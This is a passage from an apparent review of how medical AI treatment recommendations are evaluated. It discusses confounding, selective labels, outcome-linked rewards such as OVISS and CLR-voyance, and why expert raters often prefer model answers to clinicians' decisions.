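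*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how four models responded to patients' stated wishes in two cases, one involving cancer and the other chest discomfort. Each model was given each case 13 times, once with no stated wishes and 12 times with a different statement each time, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each time, the model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

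In every response, the model wrote that it had taken the patient's wishes into account. The models' ratings moved by about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. For eight of the statements, Basu specified in advance which way the recommendation should move. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations moved that way every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.5% of the time.

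It is hard to say whether the changes were too small, because nobody established how far each recommendation should have moved. The models also rated themselves, there were only two patients, and newer models may do better. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. If a model acknowledges a patient's wishes but its recommendation fails to move towards them a quarter of the time, it does not reliably let the patient choose.

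The models also had different defaults. When the patient's wishes weren't stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Patients who don't say what they want, perhaps because nobody asked, get the model's default.

Basu tested six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better in the case of the patient with chest discomfort. Asking it to score each treatment against the patient's wishes raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or one more statement out of eight. Asking it to list the patient's wishes before reasoning slightly reduced how far its recommendations moved.

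## Can patient outcomes show which decision was right?

Experts can all accept a treatment that doesn't work, so a developer needs some way to check their opinions. An outcome-linked target does this by using what happened to the patients. But each record shows the result of only one treatment, and the factors that led the doctor to choose it often affect the result too.

### The case for learning from results

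Kaul and Khurshid, whose recount of HealthBench gradings showed that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, argue that medical AI neglects what happened to real patients after treatment. They compare the field with medicine before the 1990s, when too many decisions rested on one expert's opinion and too many trials measured a stand-in for health, such as the level of a substance in the blood, instead of whether patients lived longer.

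Doctors in training spend years watching what happens to the patients they treat, while language models learn about treatment mainly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Of the general medical models whose training data Kaul and Khurshid compared, only those trained solely on health records had learned from treatments paired with their outcomes. Those models process sequences of medical events instead of language.

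Tests of medical AI also rarely judge treatment decisions by patient outcomes. Of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models in a recent review, 789 were at least nominally about treatment, and 702 of those used guidelines or human opinion as ground truth. Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks that used real outcomes.

They also warn that better predictions don't always help patients. A system that finds more polyps during a colonoscopy may find some that would never have caused harm, and the procedure itself can injure the bowel.

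They propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether the models can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They hope AI will eventually help to write guidelines instead of only reading them. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher, made a similar case to imaging specialists: "Machine learning should do better than humans, not just copy them" (quoted in Allegretto, 2023, *SIIM*).

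Kaul and Khurshid accept that most medical databases are not ready for this and recommend a gradual shift. They also accept that trials have flaws. Some enroll only unusual patients, and all measure average effects, which may not hold for a particular person.

Part of their case against expert opinion also applies to their own proposal. They argue that clinicians learn less from experience than one might think, because they never see how a patient would have done on another treatment. A database covers far more patients than any doctor sees, but it also shows only how each patient did on the treatment they received, so the randomised trials are the essential part of the proposal.

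### One patient, one result

If a patient could receive treatment A or treatment B, the better choice depends on the difference between the result under A, Y(A), and the result under B, Y(B). Only one of these results ever happens, and the other is the missing counterfactual.

Researchers therefore compare groups of patients. If patients receive treatments at random, the groups are alike on average, so a difference in their results is good evidence about the treatments. In ordinary care, doctors choose the treatments, and they often treat milder and more severe cases differently. A difference in results may then partly reflect how sick the patients were, which researchers call confounding.

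Suppose 200 patients have the same disease:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 72 of 80 recover (90%) | 19 of 20 recover (95%) |
| Severe cases | 8 of 20 recover (40%) | 40 of 80 recover (50%) |
| All cases | 80 of 100 recover (80%) | 59 of 100 recover (59%) |

Treatment B is better for both mild and severe cases, but treatment A looks much better overall because the doctors gave it mostly to patients with mild cases, who tend to recover anyway.

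Standardising corrects this by comparing the treatments on the same mix of patients. Half of these 200 patients are mild cases and half are severe. If all of them had received A, about (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% would have recovered. With B, the figure is (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5%.

Researchers often get the same answer by weighting. Each patient counts 1/*p* times, where *p* is the probability that a similar patient receives the same treatment. Mild cases had a 20% chance of receiving B, so each of the 20 who received it counts five times. Severe cases had an 80% chance, so each of the 80 who received it counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of recoveries on B is 19 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 145 out of 200, which is again 72.5%.

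Both methods need some patients of each kind to have received each treatment. If every severe case had received B, there would be no data on how severe cases do on A, and weighting could not supply them.

### When nobody recorded the severity

Suppose the doctors could see how ill each patient was, but the database doesn't record it. The rows for mild and severe cases disappear, leaving only 80% against 59%. The data would look the same if all the patients were equally ill and A really were better, so more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

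A model trained on these outcomes would recommend A for everyone, and 65% of patients would recover. The doctors did better, with 139 of their 200 patients (69.5%) recovering, because they recognised most of the severe cases and gave those patients B. So a model trained on real outcomes can still make worse decisions than the doctors whose records it learned from.

Real databases usually fall between these extremes. They contain blood tests, diagnoses and vital signs, which partly show how ill a patient is, so adjusting for them removes part of the distortion. Researchers have to judge how much remains, because it depends on facts that nobody recorded.

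### Outcomes that decisions hide

Sometimes the doctor's decision determines whether there is a relevant outcome to record. For example, a biopsy result exists only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy, so a model trained on those results learns only from patients whom doctors chose to biopsy. This is called the selective labels problem.

The problem is severe after cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up.

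Predictions can be self-fulfilling. Suppose doctors believe that patients with a certain sign never recover, and they withdraw life support from all 100 patients who have it. All 100 die. A model trained on those records predicts that the next such patient has no chance of recovery, which supports withdrawing life support again. Even if ten of the 100 would have recovered on life support, nothing in the records would show it, and the model would appear perfectly accurate.

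In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in missing outcomes with expert estimates. They used one centre's records of 2,497 patients. The outcome was known for 1,068 patients, 726 of whom had recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. For the other 1,429, doctors had limited treatment, or the patient had died of another cause such as organ failure, before anyone could tell whether the patient would recover. In an earlier study, three to five experts had read a summary of each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived if life support had continued.

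The researchers trained a neural network on the known outcomes and, to varying degrees, on the experts' estimates. For patients with known outcomes, they tested it using AUROC, a measure of ranking, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (0 is perfect). For the other patients, they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average estimate.

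| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three versions rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well, so AUROC alone gives a developer no reason to choose between them. But on patients with hidden outcomes, the version trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, usually because it was more optimistic. Using the experts' judgments narrowed that gap but made the probabilities less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Predicting the group's 68% recovery rate for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of about 0.218, which is better than either version that used the experts.

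One likely reason for the trade-off is that the model received only nine basic facts about each patient, such as age, initial heart rhythm and a movement score. Two patients can match on all nine and still look different to the doctor at the bedside. The model gives both the same prediction, which can't fit both cases if treatment continued for one patient and stopped for the other.

Nobody can tell which version is right about the 1,429 patients. The optimistic version was trained on data from patients whose doctors mostly had reason to continue treatment, so it probably overestimates patients' chances. But the experts may underestimate them, because they trained in hospitals where patients with bad signs often died after doctors withdrew treatment. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the missing outcomes, and say hospitals should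 choose between the versions openly.

### Testing for heart attacks

When an outcome is hidden for some patients, researchers can sometimes use a different outcome for them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) did this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* with emergency patients who might have had a heart attack. The definitive tests are expensive and one is invasive, so doctors test only some patients, and the rest have no test result.

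The researchers used all 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict what a test would find, then applied it to the rest. They used the model to pick out groups of patients whose doctors might have made mistakes, then checked what happened to those patients, rather than assuming that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor.

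For tested patients, the researchers checked whether the tests led to useful treatment. Overall, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, which is reasonable by American standards. But 62% of the tests, mostly in patients the model rated as low-risk, cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

Over the next 30 days, untested patients whom the model rated as high-risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events were fatal. Many of these patients had not even received an ECG, a cheap and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity, which suggests that doctors were not skipping the tests because they knew the patients were too frail for treatment.

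This was still not proof, because doctors have information that the model doesn't. The researchers demonstrated this with the ECG recordings, which they had for only some patients and had left out of the main model. Adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the main model had been overestimating their risk.

The most convincing evidence came from comparing patients who arrived during different staff shifts, because some shifts test more than others and patients don't choose their shift. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among those the model rated as high-risk, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower for the shifts that tested most.

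So these doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A model that imitated them would have learned both errors, and a simple instruction to test less would have made the undertesting worse. Outcomes were less informative about the extent of the undertesting. Depending on the assumptions, the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't ranged from 16% to almost 100% of the number tested.

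### Asking patients about their knees

Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray, and developers usually train models to reproduce that grade. Obermeyer and other researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain the patient reported. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295.

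Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Allegretto reports that the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades miss. A model trained on the grades would have missed them too, however closely it matched the radiologists.

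This study avoided the missing counterfactual because it examined current knee pain, which every patient could report, rather than the outcome of surgery. But a patient whose X-ray predicts severe pain will not necessarily benefit from a new knee, so a model that recommends treatment would need further evidence.

### When to start vasopressin

Choosing treatments is harder, especially when doctors make a new decision every hour. The AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, with survival as its reward. Patients died least often when their doctors' doses happened to match its recommendations. Two questions from Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for such research apply here: do the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients actually received the treatment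 that the model recommends?

The second question arises because researchers usually test a new policy on old records. A standard method, weighted importance sampling, estimates its average result as

Σ *wᵢ*Rᵢ / Σ *wᵢ*

where Rᵢ is patient *i*'s result. The weight *wᵢ* is the probability that the new policy would have made the same series of choices as patient *i*'s doctors, divided by the probability that doctors would make them. If the new policy always gives one definite recommendation, a single departure from it reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time, independently from hour to hour. Only 8% of patients then have 24 matching hours in a row (0.9²⁴), so a database of 10,000 patients provides direct evidence from about 800.

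*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined a narrower decision. Doctors first treat septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with norepinephrine. They may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines give little help on when to add it. The study, known as OVISS, trained a model on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with four measures of the patient's condition, including blood pressure and organ failure.

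The researchers then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

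The study was large and its results agreed across hospitals, but the finding is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers divided time into two-hour blocks, when they weighted each part of the reward equally, or when they gave slightly less weight to distant rewards. Also, among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

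Unrecorded differences could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that one such difference could be enough if it changed both the likelihood of matching the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. An effect of that size would not be unusual in intensive care. The data did not include where the infection was or when surgeons removed its source. The researchers also suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may simply be watching the patient more closely.

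They looked for signs of confounding by testing whether matching the rule predicted if a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, which matching could not affect. It did not predict this, but that is only mildly reassuring. How sick a patient was would not affect this outcome either, so the test could not have detected confounding by severity, which is the most likely kind.

*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes research in which patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often. The key factor seemed to be how ill they were by then, rather than the timing itself. In patient records, the same pattern can look like a benefit of early treatment.

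Trials are the best way to find out which decision was right. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, notes that previous randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. One of them, VASST, found fewer deaths among less severely ill patients, but a later trial, VANISH, did not confirm that early use helps, according to a trial summary on Syfrah. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the OVISS study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

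Two newer trials test when to start vasopressin. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes one that compares a lower threshold for starting the drug with a higher one in 2,050 patients and was due to finish collecting its main results in July 2026. According to Syfrah, the other trial, NoVa, compares early vasopressin with vasopressin used only as a rescue, in a planned 2,800 patients. Neither trial tests the OVISS rule itself, but if starting earlier turns out not to save lives, a rule that mostly recommends starting earlier is unlikely to save them either.

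### Trusting experts where they agree

Since expert decisions and outcomes have different flaws, several teams have combined them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts when they are consistent and from outcomes everywhere else.

One study used calls to a child-abuse hotline, where a worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. Existing models predict whether a child will later go into foster care, because that outcome is in the records. But a child can be in danger without needing to leave home, and an investigation may reduce the danger. A model trained only on foster-care outcomes would rate some of these children as low-risk, even though the workers are right to send someone.

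Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers had to infer whether workers were consistent with each other. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimated how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model was confident and that confidence came from many workers' decisions, they treated the workers as consistent and used their decision as the label. If the confidence came from only one or two workers, or the model was unsure, they used the outcome instead. This significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the foster-care label had missed.

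The method also addresses selective labels. If workers never investigate a certain kind of call, those calls have no investigation outcomes, but the model can still learn from the workers' consistent decision not to investigate.

Treating consistent expert decisions as correct is helpful if the experts are right but dangerous if they aren't. If doctors always withdraw life support from a group of 100 coma patients, the method would label all 100 as hopeless, including the ten who would have recovered. The method relies most heavily on experts in cases like this, where there are no outcomes to reveal their mistakes.

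The method can also ignore outcomes that would correct the experts. Suppose emergency doctors consistently failed to test one group of high-risk patients, like some of those Mullainathan and Obermeyer identified. The patients' later heart attacks would reveal the mistake, but the method would use the doctors' decision as the label because the doctors agreed. In the 1930s, it would also have labeled routine tonsillectomy correct, despite the evidence from areas that had cut back on it.

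De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be consistent because they share errors or biases, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions affect some demographic groups more than others. This check might reveal some biases, but it would not reveal a false belief that doctors apply to everyone. A developer could reduce the danger by investigating cases where experts' consistent decisions conflict with later outcomes, without automatically accepting either.

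### Using expert knowledge as a constraint

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used less input from experts in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They trained models on American records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer, to predict from 23 facts about each man whether he would be alive ten years later.

Some models made odd predictions, such as better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer with everything else the same. Two models trained on the same data could also make different odd predictions. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which facts should only raise or only lower the chance of survival, and built the answers into the model. For example, if two men differed only in stage, the model could no longer predict better survival for the one with the more advanced cancer.

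The constrained model predicted survival about as well as the unconstrained one, so outcomes alone were not enough to choose between them. The choice was based instead on the clinicians' knowledge, with no loss of accuracy. Using experts' beliefs about the direction of an effect is also safer than copying their whole decisions, since doctors who disagree about surgery can still agree that advanced cancer is worse than early cancer.

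Vallon and colleagues' model does not recommend treatment, and it would be risky to use it that way. Surgeons tend to operate on healthier men, so better survival after surgery may partly reflect the patients' better health. The team also had to drop men last seen alive less than ten years after treatment but kept those who had died by then, which by itself makes death look more common than it was.

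### Grading answers by what happened next

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) uses later events in a hospital stay to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The record of the stay is cut somewhere around the middle, and the model being trained sees only the part before the cut. A second model sees the whole stay and writes a question about the next step, a reference answer that at least one later event must support, and a list of grading criteria for that patient. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe suggestions. The reward is the trained model's total divided by the sum of all the positive points, with a minimum of 0.

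Their small model scored 84.91% on 7,927 hospital stays not used in training, compared with 77.83% for OpenAI's older GPT-5. The largest gain was in completeness. The small model's answers were also almost three times as long, which the researchers attribute to a reward that encourages listing every clinical step. A public hospital has used the system for more than six months to help draft patient notes.

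Nagar and colleagues describe the rewards as grounded in outcomes, but the rest of the stay mostly shows the grading model what the doctors did next. If they lowered a dose or moved the patient out of intensive care, that decision becomes the correct answer. This is closer to imitating the doctors with a very detailed marking scheme than to testing whether the dose was right.

The model's link to outcomes comes mainly from how the team selected patients. They excluded those who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the model learns only from stays that ended well. This selection has a limited effect on what the model learns. In the example with treatments A and B, doctors gave A to 80% of mild cases. Among the mild cases who recovered, 79% had received A (72 of 91), so a model trained only on the recoveries would still recommend A, although B is better for mild cases. To learn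 that B is better, the model would have to compare how often each treatment fails, but the selection removes the failures.

### Which outcome counts

Even a database with the result of every treatment for every patient would not show which results matter most. Suppose surgery for early prostate cancer raises the chance of being alive in ten years from 95% to 96%, but leaves an extra 15 men in every 100 incontinent. A model that maximises survival would recommend surgery to everyone. But leaving everything else aside, surgery is better for an individual man only if he considers death within ten years more than 15 times as bad as incontinence, and men differ about this.

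Researchers make such choices whenever they define a good outcome. Shen and colleagues counted patients who woke up with severe disabilities as having recovered, partly because many continue to improve after leaving hospital. Many other studies of cardiac arrest count severe disability as a bad outcome. The same patient's record could therefore train one model to continue treatment and another to stop. In OVISS, the evidence for the recommended rule depended on how much weight the reward gave to survival, blood pressure and the other components.

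Developers may also choose an outcome because it is easy to find. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an American programme for patients with complex needs, which used the predicted cost of care as a proxy for how much care a patient needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a model that predicted costs accurately could rank a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one.

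### When the result is the same either way

Some decisions barely affect the outcome that matters most. An example may be the starting dose of gonadotropin in IVF, one of the choices that the Chengdu models learned to copy. Kol, Castillo Farfan and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring of controlled ovarian stimulation in IVF* that doctors routinely set the dose from tests of a woman's egg supply, but that the dose does not appear to affect the rate of live births or ongoing pregnancies. They cite a 2024 Cochrane review of trials that adjusted the dose based on such tests.

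The dose affects how many eggs the ovaries produce, but chance also has a large effect. Rustamov, Wilkinson and colleagues analysed 1,851 treatment cycles in Manchester (*How much variation in oocyte yield after controlled ovarian stimulation can be explained?*, 2017). If one woman produced nine eggs, a similar woman on the same treatment might produce four to 19, and the first woman might produce five to 17 on a second attempt. Only about 19% of the variation came from things that doctors could change, and one of those was who collected the eggs. The practitioner with the highest yield collected about one and a half times as many as the one with the lowest.

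With so much chance involved, small effects on births are very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in live births from 30% to 33%, a trial would need about 3,800 women in each group. The Beijing study of a dosing tool had 119. The evidence suggests that, within the range doctors normally consider, the dose's effect on births is too small for most studies to find. It doesn't prove that the dose makes no difference, or show that any dose will do for any woman.

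The dose can still matter for safety. Rustamov and colleagues cite a review which concluded that adjusting the dose to the patient may make treatment safer, even though only one of the trials it covered found an effect on pregnancy. Safety may be becoming a weaker reason to adjust the dose, since Kol and colleagues report that a newer drug for the final step before egg collection has nearly eliminated the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation.

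In the Chengdu study, a fifth of the reinforcement learning reward depended on the model's dose being close to the recorded one. If 150 and 225 IU give a particular patient about the same chance of a birth, a developer can't use her outcome to call either dose a mistake. The better choice might then depend on her risk of side effects, the price of the drug, or how she feels about a second cycle if the first yields few eggs.

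## What does it show when raters prefer the model's answer to the original decision?

Researchers often can't tell from outcomes which of two decisions was better, so they ask experts to compare the model's answer with the original decision. The experts often prefer the model's answer. In the Chengdu fertility study, the original decision received only 22.7% of the votes. The raters may have recognised better treatment, but they may also have preferred the model's answer for reasons that make no difference to patients.

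### Four comparisons

Chris McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested a program that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. For each of 100 patients, the treating oncologist chose between the program's plan and a radiation therapist's plan without knowing which was which. The oncologists chose the program's plan 72% of the time, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account by the centre's hospital network, UHN. The figure was 83% for the half of the patients who had already had their radiotherapy, and so could not be affected by the choice, and 61% for the half who were about to be treated with whichever plan the oncologist chose. McIntosh and the senior author, Thomas Purdie, receive royalties from a company for this kind of planning technology.

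Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, studied a cancer board in Split, Croatia, where specialists from several fields agree on a plan for each patient. They gave GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model the written files for 100 consecutive cases. Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals then graded the models' answers and the board's decisions from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source. GPT-5 averaged 4.90 on the first 50 cases and 4.79 on the second 50, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34. The board's grade rose in the second 50 cases, the only ones during which it knew about the comparison, but the rise could be due to chance.

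GPT-5's lead depends partly on how the researchers calculated it. They averaged three separate grades for the model (further imaging, further pathology tests and treatment) but gave the board a single overall grade. The closest equivalent for the model is its grade for overall usefulness, which was 4.82 in the first half and 4.50 in the second. Using that grade, its second-half lead shrinks from 0.45 points to 0.16, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek scored 4.16 for usefulness in the second half, which eliminates its lead.

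*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 video visits to an American urgent-care clinic for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms. Patients first answered about 25 questions from an AI system made by K Health. The system suggested a diagnosis, tests, drugs and referrals, and a physician then saw the patient by video. Physicians could scroll down to read the suggestions, but nobody knows how often they did. Experienced physicians later scored the AI's recommendations and the treating physician's. The scores were equal for 67.9% of visits, higher for the AI in 20.8% and higher for the treating physician in 11.3%. The AI therefore scored higher in about 65% of the visits where the scores differed.

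The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped analyse the data and score the cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critique by the physician Shahriar, counts eight employees among the study's authors. It also notes that the AI's confidence was too low for full recommendations in 21% of visits with complete records. The study left those visits out, although the physicians had to treat those patients too.

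Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, compared three versions of the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report, for 200 CT scans at an American cancer centre. The original radiologist wrote one. A custom model from the company Rad AI, trained on two to five years of the same radiologists' reports, wrote another, and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 wrote the third. Raters picked a favourite without knowing the source. The published differences imply these shares:

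| Raters | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who wrote the originals | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

No group showed a statistically significant preference between the original and the custom model. Rad AI supported the study and employs or has employed several of its authors, including the corresponding author.

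### Better decisions

The simplest explanation for a model's win is that it recommended better care. The urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues has the best evidence for this, because its reviewers gave reasons. The AI did better in 71 of 111 visits where the two scores differed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. Most often, the reviewers said that the physician had skipped a useful test or treated the patient without one, had departed from guidelines, or had failed to send the patient for an in-person examination. Examples include omitting a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections and prescribing antibiotics for a virus.

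Objections like these rest on evidence rather than taste, since antibiotics don't work against viruses. The variation in the AI's lead also fits this explanation. The lead was largest for urinary complaints, where a simple test often guides treatment. The AI scored higher in 40.8% of those cases and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal complaints, each scored higher in 14.4% of cases.

But the scoring scale favoured following guidelines. It defined the best score as an appropriate diagnosis with guideline-adherent management, and the AI's developers had built guideline rules into the system. Reviewers could make exceptions, for example for a patient with travel plans and a borderline sinus infection. The study didn't follow the patients, so it can't show whether patients whose physicians scored lower did any worse.

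A high average can also hide dangerous answers. In the lung cancer study, GPT-5 scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 16. In one case, a model recommended immunotherapy without discussing the risk for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot in a major vessel.

Raters can also overlook an improvement. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar program on 61 patients with brain tumours at the same Toronto centre. The program's plans covered the tumour about as well as the manual plans and gave healthy brain tissue about 1 Gy less radiation on average, but the oncologists chose them no more often than expected by chance. The researchers could not tell whether such a small reduction matters to patients, so the oncologists may have been right to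 ignore it.

### Fewer slips, or just the popular choice

A model that imitates many decisions can also avoid individual doctors' occasional mistakes. That would be a real improvement, and some of the urgent-care results seem to show it. Reviewers faulted physicians for overlooking eye pain in a patient who wore contact lenses, a warning sign that most doctors would normally recognise. In Toronto, the program for prostate cancer learned from 99 high-quality plans that colleagues had reviewed, whereas a therapist's plan for a new patient might be better or worse than their usual work.

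The treating doctors were not asked to decide the same case again in any of the four studies or in the Chengdu study, so the results don't show whether a decision was a slip or a settled opinion. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues concluded that two of their models "outperform human practitioners in case-level decision consistency", but they had only one recorded decision per patient and did not measure how consistent the doctors were.

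Raters can prefer the model's answers even if it corrects no mistakes. Suppose two regimens are equally good, 60% of doctors favour A and 40% favour B, and the model always recommends A. For 60 patients in every 100, the original decision matches the model's, and raters who look only at the regimen call it a tie. For the other 40, the doctor chose B. If raters split 60/40 as doctors do, they prefer the model's answer for 24 of these patients and the doctor's for 16. The model wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties, although no patient would have been better off with its advice.

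The model's advantage grows as its choice becomes more popular. If 80% of doctors favoured A, the model would win 80% of the decided comparisons. The votes would be the same even if A were slightly worse than B and most doctors didn't know it. In the urgent-care result, about two-thirds of the comparisons were ties and the AI won 65% of the rest, which closely resembles the 60 to 40 example. The AI's win rate alone doesn't suggest that any of its wins were real improvements, but the reviewers' reasons suggest that some were.

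### Longer and clearer answers

Raters who see a whole answer judge the writing along with the decision. In the lung cancer study, Viculin and colleagues told the models to act as a board-certified oncologist, follow a fixed structure and cite guidelines. Graders scored the answers partly on completeness and agreement with guidelines. The researchers suggest that a "full checklist" answer may score well on such a scale. CLR-voyance's much longer answers also scored well for completeness. A board writing for colleagues has little reason to list steps they already know.

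The radiology study comes close to isolating the effect of writing, because both models worked from the original radiologist's findings. Half of the raters' 150 comments mentioned the level of detail. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the custom model. Radiologists gave GPT-4.1's impressions only about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness and seldom chose them. Oncologists rated them slightly clearer than the others but no more useful. Raters therefore don't always prefer a longer answer, and the same difference in style can make one profession less likely to choose a model's answer without affecting another profession's choice.

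In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians rated advice for patients who had left hospital, without knowing who had written it. They scored every AI system above their fellow physicians, but the lead varied widely across criteria and was narrow for accuracy. A large lead in accuracy would be expected if the AI systems had won mainly because their medical content was better.

The rater's experience may also affect how persuasive an explanation is. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with reference answers by the doctors who wrote the cases. Raters preferred AMIE's answer in 52.7% of comparisons overall, but the rate was 67% among residents, who are still in training, 55% among fellows and 36% among consultants, the most senior group. The consultants may have noticed weaknesses that the residents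 missed, or they may have had firmer habits. In either case, a study with only residents would have reached the opposite result from one with only consultants.

### What the treating doctor knew

The model and the raters often work from the same file, while the treating doctor also met the patient. If the doctor's choice depended on something nobody wrote down, it can look like a mistake to everyone else. In the earlier example, 20 patients told their doctors that they could not return for the frequent scans that treatment A requires. A rater who sees only the file will probably mistakenly side with the model in all 20 cases.

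The urgent-care reviewers had more information because they read a transcript of each video visit. They could see when a patient told the physician something that contradicted the questionnaire, such as a recent COVID-19 infection, and this was one of the most common reasons for scoring the physician higher. In other cases, the physician saw something on camera that showed the AI's diagnosis was wrong, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. With only the questionnaire, the reviewers would probably have scored the AI higher in some of these cases. They may still have missed other such cases because they didn't have the video.

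The lung cancer models received only written reports of scans and tissue samples. The board included a radiologist and a pathologist, who may have known more about a case than the reports contained. In Chengdu, the two specialists saw only anonymised case summaries and the answers, so they could not credit a doctor for responding to a patient's worries or budget.

### Habits and stakes

Raters may prefer answers that feel familiar. The custom radiology model was trained on reports by the radiologists whose reports were in the test, and those radiologists chose its impressions far more often than GPT-4.1's. They chose GPT-4.1's only 4% of the time, compared with 13.8% for radiologists who had not written the original reports. Phadke and colleagues think the custom model learned the radiologists' conventions from the local reports. This is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-4.1's impressions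 were also about twice as long as the custom model's, so the study can't show how much of the preference was for familiar conventions and how much was for shorter impressions.

In the lung cancer study, the graders came from hospitals in Mostar and Osijek, and neither model had learned from Split's records, so a preference for the local style can't explain GPT-5's high grades. The graders and the models could still have shared broader tendencies, since both relied on the same international guidelines.

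Habit can also make physicians less likely to choose a model's answer. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie told Borfitz that when the two prostate plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. Similarly, when Sivaraman and colleagues showed doctors predictions for a patient with sepsis, some of the doctors were reassured that the options made no significant difference to the risk of death, because they could then follow their usual practice.

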